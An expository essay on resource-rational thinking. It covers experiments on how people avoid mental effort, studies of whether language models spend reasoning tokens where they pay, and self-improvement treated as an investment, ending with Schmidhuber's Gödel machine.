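But such learning often stops short of the best strategy. In *Automatic discovery of interpretable planning strategies*, Skirzyński, Becker and Lieder (2021) used a computer to find near-optimal strategies for three kinds of planning problem and translate them into flowcharts that people could follow. In three large experiments, one for each kind of problem, people planned and chose significantly better with the flowcharts. In a fourth, the flowcharts helped more than feedback that told people the right decision whenever they made a mistake. These improvements imply that practice and feedback had not already taught people the best strategy.

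### Effort as a cost in its own right

So far, the main reason to limit thinking has been the time it takes. Many psychologists believe that concentrating is also a burden in itself, which people will take on only for a sufficient reward. *The Expected Value of Control* (Shenhav, Botvinick and Cohen, 2013) builds this into a theory of how people decide what to concentrate on and how hard.

They explain it with the Stroop task, in which people see the word "GREEN" printed in red and have to name the colour of the print. Reading is automatic, so "green" comes to mind first, and saying "red" takes cognitive control, the ability to pursue a goal against habit or distraction. A person has to settle which task to concentrate on (the print colour or the word) and how intensely. Each combination has an expected value:

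value of control = Σ (probability of each outcome × its value) − cost of control

Stronger control takes more effort. Suppose someone names the colour correctly 50% of the time without control, 90% with moderate control and 98% with strong control, and the effort at these three levels is equivalent to losing 0, 2 and 4 cents.

| Pay for a correct answer (cents) | Value with no control | Value with moderate control | Value with strong control |
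|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | −0.2 | −2.0 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 7.0 | 5.8 |
| 30 | 15.0 | 25.0 | 25.4 |

As the pay for a correct answer rises, the best level of control goes from none to moderate to strong. Moving from moderate to strong control raises accuracy from 90% to 98%, which is worth the extra 2 cents of effort only if a correct answer pays more than 25 cents.

Shenhav and colleagues propose that a region near the front of the brain, the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, estimates these values and sets the level of control, and that other regions carry it out. Their description of the calculation could be right even if they have the wrong region. It depends on the claim that effort itself counts against a task, apart from the time it takes, and people's choices provide direct evidence for that.

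In 1943 the psychologist Clark Hull proposed a "law of less work", according to which animals learn to choose the less laborious of two equally rewarding actions. Researchers had mostly tested the law on physical work when Kool, McGuire and colleagues (2010) tested it on thinking, in *Decision Making and the Avoidance of Cognitive Demand*. In their first experiment, people chose 500 times between two decks of cards, without being told how the decks differed. Each card showed a number in blue or purple. If it was blue, people had to say whether the number was less than five, and if it was purple, whether it was even. In one deck the colour usually stayed the same from card to card, while in the other it changed nine times out of ten, so people kept having to switch questions.

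| Experiment | People | What made one option harder | How often people chose the easier one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43 | Frequent switches between two questions about numbers | 68% |
| 2 | 24 | Frequent changes in the rule for responding to letters | 64% |
| 3 | 37 | As in 1, with new-looking options in each of eight rounds | 67% in one group, 61% in the other |
| 4 | 16 | Subtractions that involve carrying a digit | 73% |

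Kool and colleagues tried to rule out other motives. Participants in the first experiment believed the session would last an hour whatever they chose, so choosing the easier deck wouldn't let them finish sooner. Fear of mistakes doesn't explain the preference either, because 14 people had a higher error rate on the easier deck and still chose it 80% of the time. Even the 12 people who said they had noticed no difference between the decks chose the easier one 71% of the time.

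Later studies found the same preference. In *The transdiagnostic structure of mental effort avoidance*, 811 people did a similar task and chose the easier option 65% of the time. In *Investigating an effort avoidance account of attentional strategy choice* (2024), 46 of 50 people chose an easy colour task more often than one that made them judge quantities, and the group chose the easy task 87% of the time on average.

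These experiments don't show how the effort feels. *The Unpleasantness of Thinking* (David, Vassena and Bijleveld, 2024) combined 170 studies in which 4,670 participants did 358 tasks, ranging from laboratory tests to surgery and flight simulation. In all the studies, participants used the same questionnaire to rate how hard they had to work and how "insecure, discouraged, irritated, stressed, and annoyed" they felt. On a scale from 0 to 100, tasks rated one point higher for effort were rated 0.85 points higher for these bad feelings. The link was weaker in studies from Asia but still clear. It held for people with and without a university education, for novices and experienced workers, and for tasks with and without feedback or freedom to decide.

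A correlation between averages cannot establish David and colleagues' conclusion that mental effort is inherently unpleasant. Most participants got the same pay however hard the task was, so they may have resented working harder for no extra pay. People may also infer from feeling bad that they must have worked hard. And they would probably rate a task they keep failing as both effortful and unpleasant. David and colleagues checked whether ten features of the tasks and participants could explain the link, and it held, but how well people had done was not one of the ten. The average score for bad feelings was also only 35 out of 100.

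### Whether a cost can explain anything

If researchers may choose the cost of thinking freely, they can make almost any behaviour look optimal. Horvitz and Breese's formula for when to stop, t = ln(k/c)/k, shows how easy this is, because it also works in reverse. If answers improve at rate k, anyone who stops after t seconds is behaving optimally as long as each second costs them

c = k·e^(−kt)

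With k = 0.1, stopping after 5 seconds is optimal if c is 0.061, and stopping after 20 seconds is optimal if c is 0.014. Every stopping time is optimal for some value of c, so a single observation of when a person stops cannot be evidence against the theory.

The theory can be tested if each person's cost of thinking is held constant across tasks. If the same two people work on a problem where answers improve twice as fast, so that k is 0.2, the theory predicts that the first will think for 6.0 seconds instead of 5, and the second for 13.5 instead of 20. This prediction could easily fail, because it requires the same change to lengthen one person's thinking and shorten the other's. A researcher who fits a new cost to each task can no longer test the theory this way.

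The planning experiments partly answer the objection. Apart from allowances for random error, the best policy had one adjustable number, the cost of a click, whereas the rules of thumb had between three and nine. The researchers fitted these numbers to some of each person's choices and tested the predictions on the rest. The strongest evidence hardly depends on the cost. People changed where they looked when the large values moved from the first steps to the last, whereas a different cost per click would mainly have changed how much they looked.

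The preference for forward order is harder to defend. The theory did not predict it, and the researchers added it to their models with an adjustable strength. They suggest that picturing events out of order takes extra effort. That is plausible, but sceptics object to just this kind of change to a theory after the fact. The explanation needs separate evidence, such as how long people take to imagine a journey backwards.

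Lieder and Griffiths put some limit on such repairs. Their fifth step allows researchers to stop revising even if people still differ substantially from the prediction, provided the researchers have tried to model people's mental limits accurately from the available evidence. The remaining difference then counts as a real departure from resource rationality. But Lieder and Griffiths leave researchers to judge when the assumptions are realistic enough.

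Another reply is to measure separately how strongly people avoid mental effort, with choices like those in the card experiments, and use the result to predict behaviour elsewhere. The subtraction experiment offers some support for this. People who took longer over the hard problems also avoided them more, with a correlation of 0.70. But Kool and colleagues point out that people who avoided the hard problems got less practice at them, which could have made them slower.

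A bigger difficulty is that people's scores on different tests of willingness to make an effort correlate only weakly, as David and colleagues note. The card test may also measure something besides effort. *Is it cognitive effort you measure?* compares three such tests with a questionnaire and reports that some people notice which option is harder, with some evidence that noticing makes them avoid it more. The claim that people make exactly the right amount of effort will remain largely untested until researchers have a measure that carries over from one task to the next. There is much better support for the claim that people direct their thinking to where it will help most.

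### Thinking for its own sake

Some people seem to seek out mental effort. Psychologists call this tendency "need for cognition" and measure it with a questionnaire that includes statements such as "I prefer my life to be filled with puzzles I must solve." People with high scores remember more of the arguments in a text, which suggests that they put more thought into it. In some studies they also reported enjoying a mental task more than people with low scores did, but other studies found no difference.

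Effort may also become attractive through reward. David and colleagues describe an experiment in which one group of rats had to run up and down an alley five times for a reward, and another group only once. The first group later worked harder at pressing a lever. Results like this led to the theory of learned industriousness, in which effort that has often led to rewards becomes rewarding itself. But the experiment had only five rats in each group, and it measured their behavior, which is a poor guide to whether they liked the effort.

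Experiments give mixed results on whether people choose easier mental work. In Kool and colleagues' first two experiments, about one person in eleven mostly chose the harder option. These people may just have liked the colour or position of that deck. The third experiment changed the look and position of the options every round, and no strong preference for the harder one remained. In the subtraction experiment, seven of the 16 people clearly avoided the harder problems, and the other nine had no clear preference.

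*The roles of intrinsic motivation and capability-related factors in cognitive effort-based decision-making* (2024) took differences in skill into account, so that an option wouldn't count as hard just because a person was bad at it. In its first two experiments, people were fairly indifferent between the two levels of difficulty, and some preferred the harder one. The levels were close together, which may explain the indifference but not the preference for the harder one.

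*Unraveling the influence of task designs and intrinsic motivation in effort-based decision-making* (2025) modelled the two types of people directly. In its model, effort avoiders prefer the options on which they perform best, and challenge seekers prefer those on which they perform worst. Real challenge seekers probably don't go that far, because a puzzle they can never solve isn't very enjoyable.

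Millions of people play chess without being paid. David and colleagues suggest that they enjoy it because winning, improving and feeling competent outweigh the unpleasantness of concentrating. This may well be right, but it is open to the same objection as the idea that effort can become less unpleasant. Whenever someone appears to enjoy effort, one can suppose a hidden reward large enough to outweigh the unpleasantness. David and colleagues acknowledge that it may be hard to tell whether effort has become less unpleasant or brings a larger reward.

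Offering people the answer would separate some of their motives for thinking. Someone filling in a tax return would gladly accept a correctly completed one from a friend, because they were thinking only to get it done. Someone doing a crossword, however, would usually refuse the solution. The refusal shows that the solver wants something only their own thinking can provide, but not that they like the effort, since they may want the satisfaction of having worked it out.

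Most people in most of these experiments seem to treat thinking as a means to an end. They think more when it increases their reward, and they avoid it when an easier option gives them the same reward. This avoidance doesn't seem to come from a lack of ability. Among the 811 people who did the card task, those with higher IQs avoided the harder option slightly more, with a correlation of 0.21. They could presumably have handled it better than the others, but it would have earned them no extra reward. The crossword solver does have a reason to think that doesn't depend on any later decision, but that reason comes from wanting to solve crosswords, and someone with other goals need not share it.

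## Whether language models think where it pays

Language models write out much of their reasoning, so researchers can test them in a different way, by measuring how much of it goes to each problem.

Before its final answer, a model writes reasoning tokens, which are words or parts of words. Producing each one takes one run of the model, and time, energy and price all rise roughly in proportion to the number of tokens. In the theory's terms, each token is a small computation with its own cost c. According to *The Reasoning Tax*, reasoning accounts for 94.7% of the cost of running such a model in the median case, and the question and final answer account for the rest.

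The price of a token also depends on where the model runs. A million tokens from Qwen3.5-397B cost $3.60 through a cloud service and an estimated $0.14 on the researchers' own machine. The estimate assumes the machine is kept busy, and the researchers work for Lenovo, which sells such machines. The same reasoning could therefore be worth its cost in one place but not the other, and the model can't take this into account unless somebody tells it the price.

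### Where extra reasoning helps

Many developers let users choose how much a model reasons, with settings such as low, medium and high. In *GIM*, Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026) used these settings to measure how extra reasoning affects performance. They gave 820 new problems to 22 models and ran 11 of the models at several settings. They scored ability on a scale that adjusts for the difficulty of each problem, and the best and worst results were about 3 units apart.

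Going from low to high added 0.92 units for Claude 4.6 Opus and 0.62 for GPT-5.4, which is about as much as switching to a better family of models. The gains ran out at the top. GPT-5.4 Pro gained only 0.012 by going from high to its highest setting, well within the margin of error. The gains also varied with the type of problem:

| Type of problem | Average gain, low to medium | Average gain, medium to high |
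|---|---|---|
| Spatial and intuitive | 0.42 | about 0.12 |
| Quantitative | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| Logical | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Keeping to constraints | 0.17 | 0.21 |

*The Reasoning Tax* found a similar pattern in 151 test runs. Reasoning brought the best returns in competition mathematics, programming and following complicated instructions, where each step depends on the one before. It brought much less on tests that rely mainly on knowledge, because a model can't reliably work out a fact it never learned. Raising GPT-5.2 from medium effort to its highest setting added 1.5 percentage points on one such test, MMLU-Pro, and used about six times as many tokens. On the AIME mathematics competition, the same change added 2.3 points and used a little over twice as many.

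The paper scores reasoning by dividing the gain in accuracy, in percentage points, by the factor by which the number of tokens grows, and treats a score of 1 as breaking even. This score can favour the wrong amount of reasoning. Suppose a short chain of reasoning uses twice the tokens of a direct answer and adds 12 points, while a long chain uses ten times the tokens and adds 50. The short chain scores higher, at 6 against 5. But if the number of tokens in a direct answer is worth one point, the short chain has a net gain of 12 − 1 = 11 points and the long one 50 − 9 = 41. The score falls at higher effort in every model family the paper examined, but that alone doesn't show that the extra effort was wasted.

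In all these comparisons, a person chose the amount of reasoning in advance. A rational metareasoner would make that choice itself, problem by problem.

### One budget for a whole exam

Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, tested whether models do this by giving them exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions. A model saw all the questions and their point values at once, and had a limited number of reasoning tokens for the whole exam. Its instructions were to get the highest total score. It could take the questions in any order, skip some and come back to others.

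In such an exam, the cost of a token is what it could have earned on another question. For example, suppose a model has 3,000 tokens for these three questions:

| Question | Points | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 12 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 10 | 2,000 |

A model that answers the questions in order solves questions 1 and 2 and scores 15. If it skips question 1, it can solve 2 and 3 and score 22. Solving question 1 earns 3 points, but using the same tokens on question 3 would earn 10, so the net value of working on question 1 is −7.

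Fan and colleagues gave seven models 50 exams of each length: two small models trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, three Qwen3 models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, and DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Pro. They estimated the effort a model spent on each question by counting the tokens between one question number and the next in its reasoning. They calculated rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1 and measure how closely one ranking follows another.

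| Correlation of effort with | 5 questions | 10 questions | 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position in the exam | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
| Difficulty | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Point value | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

The models mostly worked from top to bottom and gave later questions less effort, especially in long exams. In 20-question exams, the five smaller models used no tokens on about half of the questions, and the two DeepSeek-V4 models used none on more than 60%. Each question's point value, set at random from 1 to 15, made almost no difference.

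Harder questions got more tokens, but this link weakened as the exams got longer and the budget tighter. Fan and colleagues conclude that the models react to difficulty once they start a question but don't plan for it. Part of the decline may have a simpler explanation, because models spend no tokens on questions they never reach, however hard those are.

The researchers also checked whether the models at least picked good questions. They gave each question to the same model separately, with up to 40,960 tokens, and recorded whether it solved the question and how many tokens it used. They then compared the questions each model had worked on in 10-question exams with the same number of questions that offered the most points per token. The overlap was 59%, exactly what chance would produce, while the overlap with the earliest questions was 76%. About a third of all tokens went to questions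 that the model had failed to solve even with the larger limit.

A model could avoid much of this by giving every question the same number of tokens. With 5 questions, the models scored 2.6 percentage points higher on average when they divided the token budget themselves than when they answered each question separately with an equal share. With 20 questions, they scored 5.0 points lower on average, and all seven models did worse. Some of that loss may come from having 20 questions in context at once.

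In another version, the prompt told the models that the questions differed in difficulty and that they should plan how to use their tokens. In the 20-question exams, the five smaller models then did substantial work on 54% of the questions, up from 40%. But the correlation between their effort and the points each question was worth fell from 0.16 to 0.08. The models had spread their tokens more evenly without shifting them toward the questions worth the most points.

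Question order hurt scores most when the hardest questions came first and were worth the least. The DeepSeek-V4 models still worked mostly from the top and scored 16 to 19 points lower than when the easy, valuable questions came first. The smaller models lost little or nothing on average, and one of them, Qwen3-32B, tended to work from the bottom up.

One weakness of the experiment that may matter is that every prompt ended with a sentence telling the model to maximise its total score and to "think through each question carefully". This could have encouraged the model to take the questions one by one, and it might reasonably have read the sentence as an instruction to skip nothing. A version that explicitly allowed skipping raised the share of questions the smaller models worked on, though by less than the planning advice did. The same pattern appeared in exams about computer code, where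 the correlation between effort and points was about 0.02.

### Forecasting what a problem will take

To weigh value against cost, an agent needs some idea of the cost. Al Nazi and Roy Dipta (2026), in *TRIAGE*, tested this in 20 models, including members of the Claude, Gemini and GPT-5 families. Each model saw about 30 questions and had to plan before starting any of them. The plan listed which questions to attempt, in what order, and how many tokens to give each. In the main test, the budget was half of what the same model had used when it answered all the questions earlier. The researchers used those earlier answers to work out what each plan would have scored, and rated it by

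efficiency = (plan's score − average score of a random order) / (best possible score − average score of a random order)

The plans averaged 0.10, barely better than a random order, when scored only on their choice and order of questions. When they also had to give a question at least as many tokens as the model had used on it before, the average fell to −0.60. The second score exaggerates the failure, because the random order did not have to guess token counts and because a model might have solved a question with fewer tokens on a second try.

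The models' forecasts were still poor. With the same questions in the same order, giving each an equal share of the tokens would have closed 57% of the gap between the two results, so the models' own allocations were worse than an equal split. The allocations were also bad when the researchers used only questions that the model had already solved, which suggests that misjudging what they could do wasn't the models' only problem.

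In one test, two of the four models also set aside tokens for nearly all the questions even though none could be answered from the information given. Reasoning before planning raised the share of unanswerable questions left out of the plan from 26% to 47% in ten models tested with and without it.

Every question in *TRIAGE* was worth one point, so it doesn't test whether models respond to differences in value. Its results do suggest that many models would miscalculate the value of a computation if they tried, because they would misjudge the resources it would use.

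### Adapting to difficulty

*Are More Tokens Rational?* (Hu, Roshan and Varma, 2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion. In its puzzles, two out of several variables determine an outcome by a known rule, and the model has to use a list of trials to work out which two. It can check one pair of variables at a time against all the trials, or it can go through the trials and cross off whatever each one rules out, which means keeping track of everything that remains.

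Hu and colleagues gave 3,000 of these puzzles to DeepSeek R1 and V3 and to two versions of Qwen3. With three variables there are only 3 possible pairs, and the models mostly checked them one by one. With 16 variables there are 120, and the models crossed off possibilities much more often. Hu and colleagues point out that the models learned to switch without an explicit reward for saving computation. They conclude that resource rationality emerges by itself when models reason at length.

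The choice of strategy also depended on the rule. Suppose 8 of 16 variables are on in a trial and the outcome is positive. If the rule is that both variables must be on, the 8 that are off can be ruled out, leaving 28 possible pairs. If the rule is that exactly one must be on (XOR), 64 pairs remain and no single variable can be ruled out. The Qwen models almost never ruled out possibilities under the XOR rule.

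Hu and colleagues think this sensibly saved effort, because XOR trials rule out less and the list of remaining pairs takes effort to maintain. The first reason doesn't hold in this example when averaged over both possible outcomes, since a trial leaves about 77 pairs if both variables must be on and about 60 under XOR. The second reason is better, because XOR requires the model to keep a list of pairs instead of a much shorter list of variables.

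However, the claim that the models chose economically depends on how many tokens each strategy would have taken on the same puzzle, and the study doesn't compare them. The models may instead have picked up the switch from human writing, in which people change methods as problems get bigger. Hu and colleagues mention another possibility, that reasoning gets longer because the models have trouble keeping track of intermediate results.

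Even if the switch does save effort, adapting to difficulty is different from weighing the value of an answer against the effort of finding it. Long division takes more steps with bigger numbers, regardless of how much the answer matters. A model whose only goal was to answer correctly, with no reason to save tokens, would also write more on harder problems. A model that weighed value against effort would write less on a hard problem if the answer hardly mattered or the model was unlikely to find it.

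An experimenter can separate the two by changing what an answer is worth while keeping the problem the same, as with the pay in the Stroop example. Fan and colleagues did this by assigning points at random, and the models' effort hardly changed.

The way models learn may explain this. DeepSeek R1's training rewarded correct final answers, and the usual training methods set the same maximum length for every problem. Using more tokens on one problem did not leave fewer for another, so nothing in this setup discouraged a habit of working hard on whatever problem came next.

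### Training with a price on tokens

A model might learn to economise if its training charged for tokens. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, based a reward on the value of computation:

reward = log P(right answer, given the question and the reasoning) − log P(right answer, given the question alone) − γ × (number of tokens)

P is the probability that the model gives to the right answer, and γ is the penalty for each token, which the researchers set at 0.1. The model wrote four chains of reasoning for each question, and the researchers trained it further on those whose reward was above the average for that question. If one chain was 10 tokens longer than another, it had to make the right answer about 2.7 times as probable to get the same reward.

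The logarithm makes this reward differ from the value of computation. Raising the probability of the right answer from 0.001 to 0.01 gives the same reward as raising it from 0.1 to 1, though only the second makes much difference to the result. Raising it from 0.6 to 0.9 is also rewarded, even if the model would have given the right answer anyway. In that case the value of computation is zero, as it was for the 60% verdict on option B.

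De Sabbata and colleagues compared their method with one that trains a model on its own correct answers without penalizing length. Averaged over four sets of questions, their method used 23% fewer tokens in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and 32% fewer in an 8-billion-parameter one, with about the same or slightly higher accuracy. To see whether the models had become more selective, the researchers separated the questions that a model could answer without reasoning from the rest.

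| Model | Training | Tokens on easy questions | Tokens on hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | No price | 128 | 195 |
| 3 billion parameters | With a price | 72 | 145 |
| 8 billion parameters | No price | 130 | 202 |
| 8 billion parameters | With a price | 89 | 139 |

The smaller model cut its reasoning by 44% on easy questions and 26% on hard ones, so it became more selective. The larger model cut its reasoning by 31% on both, so it wrote less without becoming more selective.

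*Learning When to Think* describes a model that chooses how much to reason before it begins. The researchers trained a small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, to start every response with one of three words: NoThink, Short or Long. A wrong answer earned nothing. The reward for a right one depended on the opening word and on the number of tokens that followed it:

| Tokens used | NoThink | Short | Long |
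|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1.25 | 1.18 | 1.00 |
| 800 | 1.14 | 1.14 | 1.00 |
| 3,000 | over the limit | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If Long is certain to succeed and NoThink would take 256 tokens, NoThink is the better choice when its chance of success is above 80%. Under this reward, the best opening word therefore depends on how likely the model is to succeed without more thinking.

Such a model easily gets stuck on one mode. If a mode gets slightly more reward at first, the model uses it more often, and training reinforces it. The researchers prevented this by counting answers over the limit as wrong and by adding a correction that favoured rarely used modes. The correction encouraged the model to use all three modes but did not specify which mode to use for which problem.

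The model learned to match its reasoning mode to a problem's difficulty. On 500 competition problems outside its training data, it used NoThink for most of the easiest and Long much more often for the hardest, although it was never given the difficulty ratings. Training cut its average token use on these problems by 41%, from 4,796 to 2,811, while accuracy fell from 79.6% to 78.2%. Without further training, it also used 76% fewer tokens on school arithmetic problems but only 12% fewer on the much harder AIME competition.

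An earlier version with two modes failed on a number puzzle called Countdown and ended up using only one of them. Correct solutions took about 300 tokens at both levels of difficulty, and more reasoning did not help the model solve the puzzles it got wrong. Longer thinking therefore had almost no gross value on any puzzle, so the model had nothing to learn about when to use it.

The opening word in the successful version serves as a prediction of how valuable thinking will be, and producing it takes almost no computation. But the model has learned only one fixed tradeoff between using fewer tokens and getting more answers right. Nothing in its training would lead it to choose differently if tokens became ten times cheaper or one problem became ten times as important.

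### A controller that weighs the next step

Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Thinking*, had models weigh the value of further work without extra training. They split an agent into workers, which work on the problem, and a controller, which directs them. After each round, the controller summarizes the progress, lists possible next steps and judges which is worth taking given the remaining budget. It then either sends instructions to the workers or stops and submits an answer. If a proof depends on one doubtful step, the controller might assign a worker to check that step instead of starting a new proof.

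This resembles the metalevel decision process, but with written judgments instead of expected values. The controller's own calls to the model also count towards the budget.

Dahal and colleagues compared the agent that had a controller with a simpler agent that had the same workers but chose each step in a single call that included the whole history. They used three models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, on four sets of problems. At the largest budgets, the agent with the controller scored higher in all 12 comparisons. Its average gain on each set was between 3.6 and 4.2 percentage points.

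With smaller budgets, the computation used by the controller itself could outweigh its benefits. In one set of problems, the agents had to rebuild computer programs from their documentation and behaviour. With Opus 4.8 and a budget of 400 calls, the agent with the controller scored 56.6% and the simpler agent scored 62.7%. With 1,200 calls, the agent with the controller did better, scoring 67.2% to the simpler agent's 65.3%.

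These scores include no penalty for calls within the budget, so they measure the gross value of extra computation. With GPT-5.5 on the programming problems, the simpler agent stopped after using about 18% of its 1,200 calls and scored 63.7%. The agent with the controller used most of its calls and scored 71.5%. The experiment didn't specify how many points an extra call must add to be worthwhile, so the results don't settle whether the 7.8-point gain justified the extra calls.

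The controller's persistence also came partly from its instructions. On non-programming problems, these were to continue by default and to recommend stopping only if it would stake the whole run on an answer. An agent with these instructions will tend to use up its budget whether or not it has calculated that doing so is worthwhile.

The evidence is stronger that the controller could tell good work from bad, which it must do to estimate what another step is worth. When Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on olympiad proofs, the controller's verdicts ranked a correct proof above an incorrect one about 88% of the time, compared with about 55% for the workers' own confidence, which is little better than chance. The advantage was smaller with the other two models. On chess problems the controller made results worse, apparently because further checking sometimes led it to abandon correct answers.

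### Calculation or habit

Long reasoning in most of these models looks like a trained habit. The habit is often useful, because the models reason longer on harder problems, which usually take more working out. But a model that calculated the value of its thinking would have put more effort into questions worth 15 points than into questions worth 1, and the models in the exams put in hardly any more.

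Penalizing token use during training makes a model's habit of thinking less wasteful, but the model still doesn't calculate whether more thinking is worthwhile. The three-mode model behaves as though it weighs the benefit of more thinking against the tokens required, because its training rewarded that behaviour under one particular token penalty. Bounded optimality allows an agent to rely on such a habit, but when the environment changes, the agent behaves differently from one that does the calculation.

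Dahal and colleagues' controller comes closer to a calculation, because it writes down the options and compares them with the remaining budget. Their results show that recent models can make useful judgments of this kind when prompted. Because the researchers built that step into the agent, the results don't show whether models would do it on their own.

Writing thousands of tokens on a problem is therefore little evidence that a model values thinking, or that it would give up anything else to do more of it. The model may write at length because long answers earned rewards in training. Newer models may respond better to what is at stake, and the exam with random points could test this, especially if the instruction to think through every question were removed.

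## Self-improvement as an investment in later thinking

A single computation serves one decision, while a better method of reasoning or a faster computer can serve every later one. An agent can therefore treat such an improvement as an investment, using resources once to gain a little each time it chooses. A lasting gain in the ability to reason is called a cognitive enhancement, or self-improvement if the agent makes the change to itself.

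Suppose an improvement costs I and adds g to the expected result of each of the agent's next N decisions. The agent may care less about later decisions, or be less sure of facing them, so let each decision count for a fraction δ of the one before. The improvement pays when

g + gδ + gδ² + … + gδᴺ⁻¹ = g(1 − δᴺ)/(1 − δ) > I

If δ is 1, so that every decision counts equally, the condition is simply gN > I.

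Suppose the agent in the A-or-B example faces the same kind of choice repeatedly, with a new B and one free verdict on it each time. Verdicts that are right 60% of the time don't improve its choices, so it takes A and gets 0.6. Training that raises their accuracy to 80% adds an average of 0.10 to the payoff of each decision.

| δ | Most the training can ever add | Decisions to recover a cost of 1 | Decisions to recover a cost of 5 |
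|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no limit | 10 | 50 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 11 | 69 |
| 0.97 | 3.33 | 12 | never |
| 0.90 | 1 | never | never |

With δ = 0.97, the gains from even an endless series of decisions add up to only 0.10/0.03 = 3.33, which is less than the 5 that the training requires, so the agent should decline it. If δ is the chance that there will be another decision, this agent expects to make about 33 decisions and would need to expect more than 50 for the training to be worthwhile. In general, an improvement can return more than was invested in it only if δ is greater than 1 − g/I, which here is 0.98.

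The return on training also shrinks as fewer decisions remain. An agent with 60 equally important decisions ahead gains 6 from the training and gives up 5 to get it. If it waited until it had made ten of those decisions, it would only break even, and if it waited longer, it would lose by training. A medical student and a surgeon about to retire can therefore disagree about whether to learn a new technique even if they agree about what it does. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro has stressed that changes to oneself last, but how much this matters depends on how many decisions remain.

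Different improvements to the same mind can have very different returns. If the agent doubled its speed, it could get two free 60% verdicts per decision instead of one. It would then take B only after two favourable verdicts, which adds 0.024 per decision. It would need 209 decisions to gain more than the 5 it invested, about four times as many as with the training.

### A ceiling on better reasoning

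While the options stay the same, better reasoning can't add more to a decision than the value of perfect information, which is 0.2 for A and B. An agent whose verdicts are right 80% of the time already gets half of that value, so it can gain at most another 0.10. Once its verdicts are always right, further improvement adds nothing to these choices. With δ = 0.97, perfect verdicts on all present and future decisions are worth 0.2/0.03 = 6.67 in total, so giving up 7 for any improvement would be a net loss.

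The ceiling assumes that the agent's present reasoning does no harm. The agent that didn't know its reasoning was no better than a coin toss averaged 0.55. Perfect verdicts would raise this to 0.8, a gain of 0.25, but the agent could have gained 0.05 of that by not thinking at all.

An improvement that adds new options is not subject to the limit. Suppose the training also teaches the agent to make C, which is certain to be worth 2. Each decision then brings 1.4 more than taking A, seven times the earlier limit, and the agent makes up for a loss of 5 from training by the fourth decision, even with δ = 0.97.

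C was physically possible all along, so perfect information about everything the agent could do would have included it. But an agent can't calculate the value of options it hasn't thought of. The ceiling is reliable in chess, where the rules fix the list of moves, but it gives an engineer much less guidance about what a better understanding of materials might be worth.

### When an agent may be missing something

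An agent can also underestimate what it would gain from better reasoning because the true explanation is not among those it considers. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?*, studied when it is worthwhile for a learner to consider a richer set of explanations. Their learner sees positions numbered 1 to 16, each labelled 0 or 1, and predicts the label at the next position. At first it considers only threshold rules, under which every position from some point upwards is labelled 1. The true rule may instead be an interval, where the labels return to 0 after a run of 1s.

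Noise flips 8% of the labels, so a surprising label could be an accident, a lasting exception at one position, a shift in the threshold, or a sign that the learner is considering the wrong kind of rule. The learner can spend a little to record an exception for one position, or spend c_E to start considering intervals, which may help with all H remaining predictions.

Let p be the probability that the learner needs the richer set, G its gain per prediction if it does, and L its loss per prediction if it doesn't. Expanding now instead of never is worth

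H × [pG − (1 − p)L] − c_E

This is the investment formula without discounting, with H in place of N and c_E in place of I. The learner should expand only when p is greater than (L + c_E/H)/(G + L). For instance, if G is 0.5, L is 0.1 and c_E is 4, it needs to be more than 33% sure that its present rules are wrong when it has 40 predictions left, 50% sure with 20 and 83% sure with 10. With 5 left, it should not expand even if it is certain they are wrong, because it could gain at most 2.5, which is less than c_E.

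In one of the study's cases, position 15 has twice had an unexpected label and position 16 has not come up. The evidence makes an interval rule 71% likely, expansion carries a penalty of 4, and 30 predictions remain. If position 2 comes next, the learner should expand at once, because an interval and a quirk at position 15 predict the same label there. If position 16 comes next, the learner should wait for its label, which will help to tell the two apart. When the penalty is much larger, the best choice is to record the exception and carry on. The evidence is the same in all these cases, so a learner that went by the evidence alone would make the same choice in each.

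Small neural networks trained only on the payoffs learned to follow this rule closely, but existing language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters did not. Given only the observations, the price and the number of predictions left, they made nearly the same choice whatever the observations were, although their predictions had often begun to shift towards the interval rule. When the researchers gave them the gain per prediction from expanding, all 13 became more likely to expand as that gain rose, but 11 of them did not respond to the price or the number of predictions left.

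Three models weighed the gain against price and time in about the right proportions when they could reason at length first. When they had to estimate the gain from the observations themselves, only one finished its reasoning, and its estimate was wrong. The models are small, and the researchers told them the price and the horizon, which an agent outside the laboratory would also have to estimate.

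### A machine that waits for proof

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a program that changes itself only when it can prove that the change pays. The name refers to the logician Kurt Gödel. The machine starts with an ordinary program for dealing with the world and a second program that searches for proofs. The proof searcher works from axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's own code, what it knows about its surroundings, and its utility function, such as the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life. It looks for a new program together with a proof that

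utility of switching to the new program now > utility of carrying on as before

When it finds both, the machine switches. The new program may replace any of the old software, including the proof searcher.

"Carrying on as before" includes continuing to search, so the right-hand side already accounts for any better rewrite the machine might find later. A proof therefore shows that switching now beats waiting, which is the comparison between stopping and continuing in a metalevel decision process. The utilities also reflect the time the search uses.

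A proof only has to show which utility is higher, not the exact values. Schmidhuber's example is a change that doubles the speed of one of the machine's subroutines and takes a negligible part of its lifetime to make. Suppose the subroutine takes a second and the change takes an hour to make. If the machine will run the subroutine a million more times, the change saves 500,000 seconds, far more than the 3,600 spent making it. With only 1,000 runs left, it saves 500 seconds, which is less than it took to make.

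In another of Schmidhuber's examples, the best change is to think less. The machine begins with a very general problem-solving method that needs a long set-up, but in its world the highest reward comes from pressing a lever repeatedly. A short proof shows that it should abandon the set-up and start pressing. A perfectly rational self-improver can therefore make itself simpler when that serves its goal better.

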